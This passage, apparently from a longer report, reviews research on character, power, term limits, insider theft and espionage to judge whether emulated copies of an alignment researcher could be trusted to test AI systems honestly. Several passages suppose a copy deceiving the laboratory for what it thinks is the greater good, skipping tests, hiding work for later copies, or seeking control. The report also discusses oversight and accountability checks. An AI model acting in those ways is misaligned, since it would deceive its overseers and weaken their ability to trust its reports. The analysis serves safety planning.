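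In a 1999 article, the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued from experiments like Milgram's and Darley and Batson's that people routinely explain behavior by character when the situation is the real cause. He thought there might be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. John Doris defended a more moderate view in *Lack of Character* (2002). He denied that many people are honest or compassionate across the board, but accepted narrower traits that hold in one kind of situation, such as being honest when scoring one's own tests. The schoolchildren fit this description well. On Doris's view, the woman observed in the laboratory may have only a narrow trait of being honest about bugs in public code, among colleagues who know her, and her copy would be in situations that trait doesn't cover. Doris advised people to put less faith in their character and more effort into avoiding situations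 where it would fail.

Gopal Sreenivasan replied in 2002 that Hartshorne and May had decided for themselves which acts were dishonest. A child who pockets a coin that someone seems to have left in a box may not think of it as stealing, and a child who lies to protect a friend may think loyalty matters more. If so, children who seem inconsistent to the psychologists may be consistent by their own standards. A test of honesty would need acts that the person herself regards as clearly dishonest and has no good reason to commit. Skipping the last batch of tests might not qualify, because after fifty clean batches it could seem like common sense to the copy.

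Rachana Kamtekar (2004) objected to treating a trait as a fixed habit that shows regardless of the situation. In the older philosophical tradition, a person of good character weighs everything that matters in a situation before acting, so her behavior should vary. A late student who hurries past the doorway may be weighing the claims of two people, but doing it badly. This defends the idea of character against the experiments, but it gives the laboratory little reassurance, because someone with good values and good judgment may still disobey.

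Christian Miller, in *Moral Character* (2013), takes the experiments as evidence that most people have stable traits that are neither virtues nor vices. Many people will cheat if they expect to get away with it, but only to the extent that they can still think of themselves as honest. Such a trait is predictable once someone knows about it, and a faithful copy would inherit it. The main risk would then be that the copy breaks trust when it has an excuse. It could tell itself that the harm may be simulated, that someone else made the promise, or that the laboratory wronged it first.

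### From many acts to one

The psychologist William Fleeson proposed a view of traits that fits much of the evidence on both sides. In work he published in 2001, people recorded their behavior several times a day for two or three weeks. A typical person varied widely, and might be talkative at noon and silent by three, but their average behavior hardly changed from week to week. Fleeson therefore described a trait as a distribution of behavior with a stable center and a wide spread.

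A standard result in statistics, the Spearman-Brown formula, shows how weak consistency between single acts produces strong consistency between averages. Let r be the correlation between any two single acts, and let n be the number of acts in a record. The correlation between the averages of two separate records, each of n acts, is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0.2 and n is 16, this is 3.2/4, or 0.8. Accidents that affect single acts, such as a bad mood or an unusual temptation, tend to cancel out over sixteen acts. We could therefore learn a great deal about how honest the researcher would be over her next sixteen temptations from how honest she was over the last sixteen.

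The laboratory may care about a single act, such as whether a copy reports the flaw it finds on Friday. The accidents that affect that act have nothing to cancel them. The correlation between an average of n acts and one new act is

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r),

which for the same figures is 0.8/2, or 0.4.

| Acts in the record | Correlation with the average of an equally long record | Correlation with one new act |
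|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The right-hand column never rises above the square root of r, about 0.45 here, however long the record becomes. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only a fifth of the variation in what people do on a single occasion. The rest depends on the occasion, or on how that person happens to respond to it, so watching the researcher for another twenty years would barely improve the prediction.

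### People selected for reliability

That describes how well records distinguish people across a whole population, most of whom are neither very honest nor very dishonest. A laboratory would choose from the most honest end. Suppose that people behave honestly on 80 percent of tempting occasions on average, and that single acts again correlate at 0.2. In a common statistical model, the beta-binomial, someone with 16 honest acts out of 16 has a (3.2 + 16)/(4 + 16), or 96 percent, chance of being honest on the next occasion. Choosing a person with a clean record therefore cuts the chance of a dishonest act from 20 percent to 4 percent, even though the record's correlation with that one act is only 0.4.

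Like the rule of three, the model applies only to the kinds of occasions already in the record. How useful it is for a laboratory to select people with clean records therefore depends on how those people respond when the situation changes, and most of the famous experiments cannot show that.

In Milgram's and Darley and Batson's studies, each person faced the choice once. In Darley and Batson's study, 63 percent of students with time to spare helped, compared with 10 percent of those who were late. Perhaps being late made every student less likely to stop. Or perhaps about half the students would help only if they had time, a tenth would help regardless, and the rest would never help. Both explanations predict the same averages. If the first is right, the laboratory could not find anyone immune to hurry. If the second is right, it would only have to find the tenth who help regardless. An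 experimenter would have to watch the same people in both situations to tell which explanation is correct.

The month-long game did something close to this, and about 40 percent of its players kept cooperating through the final rounds while the others learned to defect. This is good evidence that average behavior can change without everyone changing. But the experimenters identified the steady cooperators by watching them play the final rounds of hundreds of games. A laboratory could watch copies face deletion hundreds of times, but it could not do this with an original.

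Two small experiments on hospital nurses come closer to testing people trained and selected for trust. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had a doctor the nurses didn't know phone them when they were alone on their wards and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade them to act on such a call, yet 21 of 22 set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug, the name of a doctor the nurses knew, and wards where the nurses could talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were prepared to give the overdose. The studies differ in several ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered most, but nearly all the nurses failed when they faced an unfamiliar drug with no one to consult.

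## Experiments on how power changes behavior

The nurses who set out to give an overdose were obeying a doctor. A copy whose report determines whether the laboratory goes ahead with its AI system would be more like the doctor, because other people would act on what it said. Roger Dearnaley cited the saying that power corrupts as an argument against uploads. Psychologists have tested that saying since the 1970s by giving people control over others and observing how they use it.

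### Approach and inhibition

In 2003 Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published the approach-inhibition theory, which became the leading account of what power does to people. They define power as the relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* distinguishes this from status, which is the respect that others grant. An emulation whose report could stop an expensive project would have power even if nobody at the laboratory respected it.

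According to the theory, powerful people have more chances to get what they want, and fewer people can punish or obstruct them. These conditions activate what psychologists call the behavioral approach system, which moves people toward rewards. As a result, powerful people feel better, notice opportunities more than dangers, and rely more on quick judgments and stereotypes. They are worse at judging what others think. They are also less restrained, so they interrupt, tease, flirt and take second helpings more often.

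People without power face more threats and constraints, which activate an inhibition system. They become watchful, think harder before acting and read other people more accurately. In one study of US Supreme Court opinions, justices writing for a minority reasoned in more complex ways than those writing for a unanimous court.

A copy could decide the fate of an AI system but not whether it will itself continue to exist. It would be both powerful and powerless, so the theory gives conflicting predictions about it. *Power corrupts, but control doesn’t* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, which high positions usually combine, and attributes the antisocial effects to power over others. A copy would have that power but hardly any control over its own life, a combination that is unusual among managers and experimental volunteers.

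### Whether power changes people or exposes them

An older view is that power only lets people do what they already wanted to. Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, combines this with the view that power changes people. She thinks it changes them mainly by making them pursue whatever goal is foremost in their minds with more energy and less distraction. That goal may come from their character, their job or something they have just noticed.

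This would explain why experiments on power often disagree. Galinsky and colleagues (2003) proposed in *From power to action* that power leads people to act, whatever the action is. As Guinote describes their results, powerful people were more generous than others in tasks that involved helping, and more selfish in tasks that offered a personal gain. In Guinote's own later experiment, people thought about either a working day or a day off, then read information about work and social life. Powerful participants concentrated on the information that suited the day, while powerless participants' attention changed less with the type of day.

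If Guinote is right, power may make a person's conduct depend more on the situation. A researcher who was equally careful everywhere might, as an emulation with power, be extremely careful while focused on the test results and careless when focused on something else. Power would also make strong convictions affect conduct more. Guinote cites a finding that the more power chief executives have, the more their companies' actions reflect their personal politics.

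If power corrupts, most people should behave worse once they have it. If power instead reveals what people are already like, the differences between them should grow, and some should behave better. The second possibility would be better for a laboratory choosing whom to copy, as long as it could identify in advance the people who would behave better.

### Supervisors and their workers

In 1972 David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers they never met. Half the students could reward workers with raises or penalize them, for example by transferring them to another job. The others had to rely on persuasion. MacLellan (2013) summarizes the results in *Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”*. The students with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers, of which only 16 percent relied on persuasion. They rated their workers lower than the other students did, and were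 less likely to attribute the workers' efforts to the workers' own motivation. When asked, 35 percent of them said they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79 percent of the students without powers.

Offering a raise betrays no one, so the supervisors' heavy use of these powers is weak evidence of corruption. Their low opinion of their workers is more worrying, because a copy that came to see the laboratory's staff the same way might stop taking their objections seriously.

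Kipnis's experiment was small, and MacLellan found no published replication, even after asking several specialists. His own pilot had seven participants. He reports that those with powers used them in only 1 of 12 attempts, and suggests that norms of management have changed since 1972. But he counted only threats of punishment. Every participant with powers also offered a raise, which was one of the powers in Kipnis's experiment, so his figure is not comparable to Kipnis's.

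### Leaders dividing money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues report two more informative experiments, with larger samples and real money, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They picked leaders at random from Swiss business students, so that people who wanted power could not seek it out. Each leader decided how to divide money with one or three followers, who had no say. The leader could keep a default division, share more equally, or gain 50 points while the followers lost a total of 60. Some leaders could also choose to gain 150 points while the followers lost 180.

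In the first experiment, 162 leaders each made a single decision. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader would choose one of the harmful options.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, the students first said what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 percent chose the harmful option, and the experimenters told everyone the result. Then 168 of the students became leaders and made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. All the leaders began with one follower and three options. Seventy-two of them, chosen at random, gained two more followers in the second stage and the 150-point option in the third.

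Among leaders who had rejected the harmful option beforehand, 47 percent of those who gained no further power never chose a harmful option in the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power. The estimated chance that a leader with growing power would choose a harmful option all five times in a stage rose from 20 to 25 and then to 39 percent. Among the other leaders, it stayed between 13 and 15 percent.

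Several weeks earlier, the students had completed a personality questionnaire that measured honesty. Leaders who scored higher made fewer harmful choices at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty reduced the effect of power, and concluded that it did not protect leaders. Honest leaders may still have ended up behaving better than the rest, since they started out better. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate protective effect.

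### Why the leaders took more

Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Let x be the amount a leader takes, n the most that the social norm allows, and l the leader's gain from each unit taken. Going beyond the norm causes discomfort, which costs the leader θ for each extra unit. If L is the leader's starting money, the leader's utility is

L + lx − θ max(x − n, 0).

It pays to go beyond the norm only if l is greater than θ. Bendahan and colleagues assume that θ falls as power grows.

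A clean record does not show how close someone is to the threshold. Suppose that l is 1, and that θ is 1.2 for one leader and 4 for another. With little power, both leaders stop exactly at the norm, so their records are identical. If more power halves θ to 0.6 and 2, the first leader takes as much as possible, while the second still stops at the norm.

However, the experiments do not establish that θ fell. Breaking the rule at all might cause a fixed amount of discomfort, like the copy's limited dislike of betrayal, and a bigger prize could then outweigh it without any change in the leader's character. In the second experiment, most of the increase came in the last stage, when the 150-point option appeared. The increase after leaders gained only followers was small enough to be chance (p = 0.06).

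Having more followers had a clearer effect in the first experiment, but it also spread the harm across more people. When the 50-point gain came from one follower, that person lost 60 points, while three followers lost 20 each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the choice feel less harmful.

Both complications would apply to a copy. Leverage over AI development would give it more to gain, and the harm from a hidden flaw might be spread over millions of strangers. A laboratory has reason to worry about the combined effect even if power itself doesn't change a person's values.

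### Power that people only remember

Many experiments have participants write about a time when they had power over someone, without giving them any power during the experiment. The experimenter then compares their behavior with that of people who wrote about something else. The method is cheap, and Guinote finds that its results generally resemble those of other methods.

Sturm and Antonakis (2013), in *Interpersonal Power*, are more critical, warning that such prompts can create demand effects, in which participants guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly. Someone who has just written about being the boss may take more because bosses are supposed to behave that way. Remembering power may also bring back a particular job or quarrel, which could affect behavior for reasons unrelated to power.

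Some well-known results have also failed to replicate. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who recalled having power were worse at taking another person's perspective. *Many Labs 3*, a 2016 project that repeated ten psychological experiments at 20 universities and online, included one from that paper and found essentially no effect. In related work on social status, Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2012 that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. Minah Jung and colleagues repeated both traffic studies and reported in 2023 that they found no such tendency.

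The leaders in the Swiss research controlled real money, so failures like these do not cast doubt on its results. Feelings of power may also still matter in some cases. LSE describes a field experiment in which 108 managers were studied over ten workdays and received a prompt about power on half of those days. In the published paper (2018), Trevor Foulk and colleagues report that managers behaved more abusively on days when they felt powerful, though less so if they were agreeable. The managers reported their own conduct, so demand effects could have influenced their answers.

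### People who use power well

Power corrupts some people more than others, as Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* points out. Researchers have paid particular attention to two traits.

Moral identity is how important being moral is to a person's picture of themselves. In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues asked students to write about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool, knowing the pool might run out if everyone took too much. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Of those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5, and students with a strong one took about 5.5. Power seems to have made some students greedier and others more restrained, as the exposure view predicts.

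People with a communal orientation tend to respond to others' needs without keeping track of what they are owed in return, while people with an exchange orientation expect favors to be returned. Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) selected students of both kinds and had them divide a set of tasks between themselves and an absent participant. When they had power, exchange-oriented students left more of the work to the other person, while communally oriented students took on more of it themselves.

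There is only limited evidence that people with a strong moral identity or a communal orientation become more responsible with power, though a laboratory would welcome that finding. The students in DeCelles and colleagues' experiment only remembered having power, so its results share the weaknesses of that method. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the power amounted to assigning a stranger some extra work. When leaders controlled real money, honesty did not noticeably protect them from corruption. Perhaps honesty is the wrong trait to measure, since someone can truthfully announce that she is keeping most of the money. Or the protection such traits give may disappear when the temptation is larger. No experiment has measured moral identity, communal orientation and honesty in the same people and then given them real power.

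Guinote also cites a study of 73 organizations, in which chief executives who scored high on social responsibility led more ethically. These executives held real, lasting power, but nobody assigned them to their posts at random, and some may have behaved well because their organizations demanded it.

Some traits that look good on a reference, such as conscientiousness, may not help. In the Swiss experiment, harmful choices increased more over time among conscientious leaders. Bendahan and colleagues hesitate to interpret this because the pattern covers leaders with and without extra power. But it resembles the French finding that conscientious people gave stronger shocks. Together, the results suggest that a laboratory should not rely on conscientiousness alone.

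The effect of power was also more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. Mead and colleagues (2018) suggested that narcissism, especially its exploitative and entitled side, might explain the difference, because they expected power to increase it most in people with high testosterone. An emulated brain would have no glands, so its builders would have to supply the effects of hormones. They might choose safer levels than the original person had, but her record would then be weaker evidence about the copy.

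An invitation to have one's copies steer AI development might attract people who want that influence. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland reported in 2007 that people who answered a newspaper advertisement for a study of "prison life" were more aggressive and authoritarian, and less empathetic, than those who answered an otherwise identical advertisement without those words. A laboratory could reduce this risk by approaching people who had not applied, though candidates would still choose whether to accept.

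### Accountability

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson expected accountability to limit the effects of power, because people who must justify their actions are still constrained. In 2012, Diana Rus, Daan van Knippenberg and Barbara Wisse published two experiments and a survey that tested this. Powerful leaders acted less selfishly when they had to account for their decisions.

The kind of accountability may matter too. In experiments that Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau published in 2013, participants could take financial risks at someone else's expense. Powerful participants made less selfish decisions when they had to explain how they had decided than when they had to answer only for the result.

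A laboratory could hold a copy accountable for its reasoning even if the copy expects to be deleted before the results of its report become known. Before deletion, the laboratory could require each copy to show which tests it ran, what it left out and why, and have a biological researcher question it before accepting the report. The questioner would have to understand the work well enough to recognize a bad explanation, which might be difficult if the copies worked much faster than people.

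The Swiss leaders faced no such questions. They were anonymous, and the rules let them choose whatever they liked, so the rates of harmful choices are probably higher than they would be under supervision. Bendahan and colleagues recommend limiting leaders' discretion and suggest that future experiments include some risk of getting caught.

### Legitimate and insecure power

How people use power also depends on whether they think they deserve it and expect to keep it. According to Guinote, people whose power seems unfair or unstable feel threatened, perform less well and watch others' emotions more closely. Caregivers and teachers who feel powerless despite their position become agitated and punish children more. She concludes that powerful people often respond to threats by asserting themselves more harshly.

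A copy's power would be extremely insecure, because the laboratory could withdraw it at any moment and the copy might doubt that a program had any right to influence the future of AI. On Guinote's account, this insecurity could make the copy defensive, for instance when staff questioned its findings. Under the approach-inhibition theory, however, insecurity also restores some of the caution that power removes, so the copy might check its work more carefully. The experiments Guinote describes don't show which response would be stronger in someone with no prospect of keeping their power.

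Making the copy feel secure and deserving would be a risky remedy, because feelings of legitimacy can turn into entitlement. Guinote links powerful people's selfish behavior to the belief that they contribute more and have therefore earned more. An alignment researcher would have some grounds for believing this if her colleagues had told her that her judgment is exceptional and a laboratory had chosen to copy her a thousand times.

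The laboratory may do better to define the copy's power as a duty. Guinote reports that people tend to associate power with responsibility in collectivist cultures and with personal opportunity in individualist ones, and that powerful people sacrifice more for their groups in collectivist cultures. Powerful people also tend to prioritize the goals of their role. A copy whose role was to find flaws, and whose colleagues treated a reported flaw as a success, might therefore pursue that goal more energetically. This would depend on the copy continuing to accept the role.

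### An evolutionary hypothesis

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed an evolutionary explanation for why people might sincerely expect to use power well and then abuse it. His blog posts *Why Does Power Corrupt?* and *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* describe a young revolutionary who tells his tribe that its leaders are corrupt and that he would do better. He believes this, which helps him convince others, but once in charge he comes to behave much like the leaders he replaced. Yudkowsky suggested that evolution favored this combination because sincere promises helped our ancestors gain power, and exploiting that power helped them leave more descendants.

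If this is right, the researcher's honest belief that her copies would use power well is very weak evidence that they would. A faithful copy would inherit both her sincerity and the disposition to abuse power. It would have no descendants who could benefit, but evolved desires persist after they stop serving their original purpose.

Of the Swiss leaders who rejected the harmful option and then gained power, 81 percent went on to choose a harmful option. In this they resemble the revolutionary, except that they had said what a responsible leader should do, not what they themselves would do. Among leaders who gained no extra power, 53 percent also broke the rule they had endorsed, which means that much of the gap between leaders' words and conduct did not come from gaining power.

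There is some evidence that powerful people revise their principles after they act. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* quotes research by Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval (2012), who found that people adjusted their principles to match their actions, mainly those who behaved more selfishly and had more bargaining power. This fits Yudkowsky's account, but ordinary self-justification would explain it too.

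Abuse of rank also appears early in life. In a study that Guinote describes, five-year-olds in a high-ranking position gave fewer stickers to a child in need, even when the experimenters had assigned the rank. But the children may have learned this behavior from adults, and cultural differences among adults suggest that upbringing has a considerable influence.

Studies of other primates may help show what evolution favored. Keltner and colleagues (2008) draw on them for a model in which powerful individuals and those below them influence each other. If groups could remove leaders who abused their position, evolution might have favored leaders who exploited others only when they couldn't retaliate. No one could retaliate against a copy that was about to be deleted, so this version of the hypothesis is hardly more comforting than Yudkowsky's.

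In a better test, researchers would pay people for accurate private predictions of their own conduct, then give power to a randomly chosen half, keeping the prize and the harm to each victim the same for both groups. Yudkowsky's hypothesis implies that the people with power would fall further short of their predictions. If both groups fell equally short, general overconfidence would be enough to explain the result.

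Yudkowsky advises keeping some rules even when breaking them seems right, especially the rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe. A copy that followed this advice would become suspicious of its reasoning if it concluded it had to deceive the laboratory to prevent a disaster. The advice makes sense even if the evolutionary story is wrong, because the copy could not easily tell a sound argument for taking control from a convenient one.

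### Small powers and large ones

The participants in these experiments had little to gain, and the experiments were short. In the second Swiss experiment, participants earned $59 on average and $98 at most, and the leaders made all fifteen decisions in a single game. Even the managers were followed for only ten workdays, so the experiments could not show whether people who hold power for months get used to the responsibility or come to feel entitled to their position.

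The samples were mostly students, many from business schools. MacLellan cites research in which MBA students scored higher than working managers on a test of Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others. MacLellan also cites studies in which business and economics students cooperated less than nurses. A researcher in her forties with a long record of honesty might respond differently, but the experiments cannot show whether she would do better.

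Participants also faced a different kind of temptation. They could take money from a stranger or leave someone else with more work, and they knew this was selfish. A copy with leverage would more likely have to decide whether to mislead the laboratory for what it believed was everyone's benefit. No participant in a power experiment has held leverage over a whole technology or had reason to think that obeying the rules might be more dangerous than breaking them.

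## Trusted people with unusual leverage or near the end of a post

Mayors, intelligence officers and heads of state face larger temptations than students in an experiment, and for years. But such posts are not filled at random, so when people in them behave differently from others, the cause may be the kind of person who gets the post. Term limits help with this problem because they end an official's time in a post on a known date, whatever the official is like.

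### Governors who cannot run again

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied US governors from 1950 to 1986. Some states let their governors run again and others did not, and under a two-term limit only a second-term governor had no election ahead. *Lecture 12 Politicians II*, a set of course slides, gives the regression as

P = ζ + ψ + γT + αZ + ε.

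P is a policy, such as the level of taxes, in one state in one year. ζ accounts for that state's permanent differences from others, ψ for whatever affected every state that year, and Z for other influences such as the state's income. ε is the remaining variation. T is 1 if the governor cannot run again and 0 otherwise, so γ measures how much policy changes when the governor can no longer be re-elected.

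Besley and Case found that taxes and spending changed when a Democratic governor faced a term limit. State minimum wages and rules on compensation for injured workers changed as well, and they add that the Democratic Party seems to have done worse in elections afterward. A governor in a last term still has a party that must face the voters, much as the Friday copy has other copies that will outlast it. Concern for the party apparently did not keep these governors from changing policy.

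These effects may depend on the period. Besley and Case reported in 2003 that governors who could not run again had taxed and spent more than those who could in the mid-twentieth century, but that the gap had gradually disappeared. List and Sturm found that electoral incentives strongly affected environmental policy between 1960 and 2000.

A governor who raises taxes in a last term has not breached anyone's trust and may be acting out of conviction. Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, argue that politicians with less to gain from re-election choose policies closer to their own preferences, which helps voters see which politicians share their views. Similarly, a laboratory that runs an emulation for a week might learn more about its values from the last afternoon than from the rest of the week.

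The regression compares each state with itself, so lasting differences between states cannot explain the result. Differences between governors still might, because a second-term governor has more experience than a first-term one and has won reelection where other governors lost.

### Audited mayors in Brazil

Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, tried to rule out these other explanations and measured theft rather than policy. In 2003 Brazil's government began choosing towns by public lottery and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan read the audit reports on 476 towns and added up the money involved in rigged contracts, diverted funds and inflated bills. The audits covered spending back to 2001, so for much of the period mayors could not have been behaving well because they expected an audit.

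Corruption involved 5.5 percent of the audited money in the 270 towns with a first-term mayor and 7.4 percent in the 206 towns with a second-term mayor, who could not run at the next election. Ferraz and Finan report this as 27 percent less corruption in the first-term towns. They then narrowed the comparison in several ways.

| Comparison with second-term mayors | Extra share of money involving corruption in the second term | Explanation it addresses |
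|---|---|---|
| All first-term mayors | 1.9 points | |
| All first-term mayors, adjusted for town, mayor, state and audit round | 2.7 points | Measured differences between towns or mayors |
| First-term mayors who had beaten an incumbent, adjusted for the margin of victory | 2.8 to 4.7 points | Unmeasured differences between towns |
| First-term mayors who later won re-election | 4.0 points | Voters re-elect abler politicians, who may also be abler thieves |
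| First-term mayors who had been mayor before | 3.8 points | Mayors learn to steal with practice |

The third comparison uses close elections. When a race is nearly tied, luck largely decides whether the incumbent wins. A town where the mayor barely won a second term should therefore resemble one where the mayor barely lost to a newcomer, even in ways nobody has measured. Only 328 towns had an incumbent who ran, so these estimates are imprecise and the lowest is small enough to be due to chance, but all of them are in the same direction.

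Auditors also found violations that voters would hardly notice, such as badly stored medicine, or health money that a mayor had spent on teachers' salaries. On these, first-term mayors did no better than second-term mayors. If mayors simply became worse people in office, or better at breaking rules, second-term mayors should have committed more of both kinds of violation. The prospect of another election seems to have improved only the conduct that voters could see.

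The lost incentive also mattered less where outside scrutiny could replace it. Ferraz and Finan found little difference between first and second terms in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. In towns without local media, the prospect of re-election reduced corruption by 9 percentage points. This is encouraging for a laboratory, which cannot give the Friday copy a future but can arrange for an outsider to examine the copy's work.

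Corruption was common even among the mayors who could run again, since auditors found it in 79 percent of all the towns. Losing the incentive of reelection made it about a third worse. The data do not show whether every mayor stole a little more in a second term or a few stole much more, because each town appears only once. Mayors could also return after sitting out a term, and 12 percent of the second-term group did, so a truly final term might have had a larger effect.

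### What a clean first term proves

Ferraz and Finan interpret their results with a model that also shows when a good record is informative. In the model, some politicians are honest and the rest are corrupt. In a first term, a corrupt politician gets a chance to take an amount r. He leaves it if r is less than the value of a second term, δ(μ + E), where μ is the amount he can expect to take in that term, E is his enjoyment of office, and δ discounts the future. In a second term he has no later term to wait for, so he takes whatever he can.

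Let π be the share of politicians who are honest and λ the chance that a corrupt one behaves in his first term. After a clean first term, voters should put the chance that their mayor is honest at

π / (π + (1 − π)λ).

Suppose half of all mayors are honest. If only 20 percent of corrupt mayors behave in their first term, a clean first term raises the chance that a mayor is honest from 50 to 83 percent. If 80 percent of them behave, the chance rises only to 56 percent, and 44 percent of reelected mayors will steal in their second term.

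Good conduct is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness when strong incentives produce it, as with the bug the alignment researcher reported in her public code. A laboratory would learn more from the parts of her career in which misconduct was least likely to be caught, such as her work on a private dataset that nobody else ever used.

The model's two types are too simple, since many people's honesty depends on how much they stand to gain. But the result holds for any mixture of people in which incentives restrained some who would otherwise have acted corruptly.

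### Employees on their way out

Private employers see a similar change when people leave. In a 2009 survey by the Ponemon Institute, which studies data security, 59 percent of 945 Americans who had recently left or lost a job admitted taking confidential company information. Symantec, which sold software to prevent such losses, paid for the survey. Taking some kinds of information, such as a contact list, is also less serious than taking a design. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program studied cases in which employees stole intellectual property and found that more than half of them took at least some of it within about a month of leaving. The CERT cases include only people who got caught, and employers may search the records of departing staff more carefully than anyone else's.

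Neither source separates the effect of losing an old incentive from the effect of gaining a new one. An employee about to join a competitor no longer has to please the old employer, and also has a use for its customer list. The Friday copy has no next job, so these figures probably overstate the effect deletion alone would have.

One motive for theft, a sense of entitlement, could carry over to an emulation. The CERT researchers found that many thieves felt entitled to work they had helped create. A copy that had spent months designing a safety test might feel the same and hide the design where later copies could find it.

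People can also betray a trust long after they leave. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a report for the US defense research center PERSEREC, Herbig (2017) examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offenses. Ten no longer had a security clearance and relied on memory, and two others had kept classified material to sell after they lost their access. Deleting an emulation would prevent this kind of betrayal, but an archived copy would still know everything it had learned.

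### Spies with security clearances

A security clearance is the closest thing most governments have to a certificate of trustworthiness. Investigators look into a person's finances, contacts and past before officials grant access to secrets. In Herbig's report, 138 of the 209 held a clearance when they began spying, 62 did not, and the status of the other 9 is not given in the sources.

Those 138 people began spying over 69 years, or about two a year. According to the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information in October 2019. Two new spies a year among that many people is about 1 in 2.1 million. Over a twenty-year career, the risk is about 1 in 106,000, or about 1 in 11,000 if the authorities ever identify only a tenth of spies. The number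 of cleared people has varied, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* put it at more than 4.9 million that year, but espionage would be rare at any plausible number.

Most vetted people, then, never commit this kind of betrayal. The same figures are weaker evidence of how they would respond to temptation, because nobody knows how many of the four million have ever had a serious chance to sell a secret. The law, their employers and their families also still restrain them.

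Herbig's report offers some evidence that opportunity matters. Of the 138 spies with clearances, 95 (69 percent) held one at the top secret level or above, while in 2019 only a third of cleared people were eligible at that level. Taken at face value, these figures imply that people with the highest clearances were between four and five times as likely to become spies as those with lower ones, although investigators had examined them more thoroughly. The comparison is rough, because the proportions differed in earlier decades and the authorities may watch people with top secret access more closely. But foreign governments also want the best secrets, and they would presumably try harder to recruit a copy that could decide the fate of an AI system than one doing routine work such as proofreading.

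In some cases the person did not change. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Rita Velazquez while she was a graduate student, and she recruited a fellow student, Ana Belen Montes. Both trained in Cuba in 1985 and then went to work for the US government. Montes became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency and passed reports to Cuba for 17 years. The successful career her employers saw was consistent with her loyalty to Cuba throughout.

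In other cases, new circumstances seem to have mattered more. Benjamin Bishop, a retired lieutenant colonel with a top secret clearance, was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference in Hawaii in 2011. They became lovers, and he told her about nuclear war plans and missile defenses. Herbig found that a third of the 209 had reportedly been in trouble with debt in the months before they began spying, and that about a tenth had recently started an affair. A financial crisis seems to have been the immediate trigger in 16 cases, and a quarrel, often at work, in another 16.

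These numbers are incomplete and have no comparison group of cleared people who never spied. Suppose a tenth of cleared people and a third of spies are in trouble with debt. Debt would then make spying a little more than three times as likely, raising the yearly risk from 1 in 2.1 million to about 1 in 650,000. Almost everyone with debts stays loyal, so even a real trigger is nearly useless for predicting what one person will do.

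A copy would have no mortgage, no divorce and no use for a bribe, which removes many of these triggers but not all of them. Among people who began spying after 1990, money was a motive for 28 percent, divided loyalties for 22 percent, and smaller groups acted out of resentment or a wish for recognition. Sixty-eight percent received no payment. Herbig also includes people who gave secrets to the press, such as Edward Snowden, a contractor who exposed US surveillance programs in 2013. Some people consider him a traitor, while others think he was loyal to the public. A copy that disclosed a dangerous flaw because it did not trust the laboratory to act on it would divide opinion in the same way.

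### Removing people before they fail

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons, then keeps watching them for signs that they have become unreliable, such as heavy drinking, drug use, negligence or emotional trouble. Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University who studied the program, reported that it removed roughly 3 to 5 percent of its members each year from 1975 to 1990. In the mid-1970s, that was about 5,000 people out of some 120,000.

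Hardly any of them had betrayed anyone. The program removes people because they might become unreliable, so its figures measure how often supervisors lose confidence in people, not how often those people break trust. Still, everyone in the program had passed the initial screening, and supervisors withdrew their trust from about one in twenty-five each year. A copy restarted from a saved file would avoid much of this, since the laboratory could always start it from a day when the researcher was sober, rested and calm.

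Continuous screening also misses some misconduct. In 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base had cheated on routine proficiency tests, and it eventually implicated more than 90 of them. Many apparently came to see sharing answers as normal because commanders treated anything below a perfect score as a failure.

The military also guards against individual failure by requiring two authorized people for any critical task involving a nuclear weapon. Two copies of the same researcher would literally meet such a requirement but wouldn't serve its purpose, because they would be likely to fail in the same way.

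### Arkhipov and Petrov

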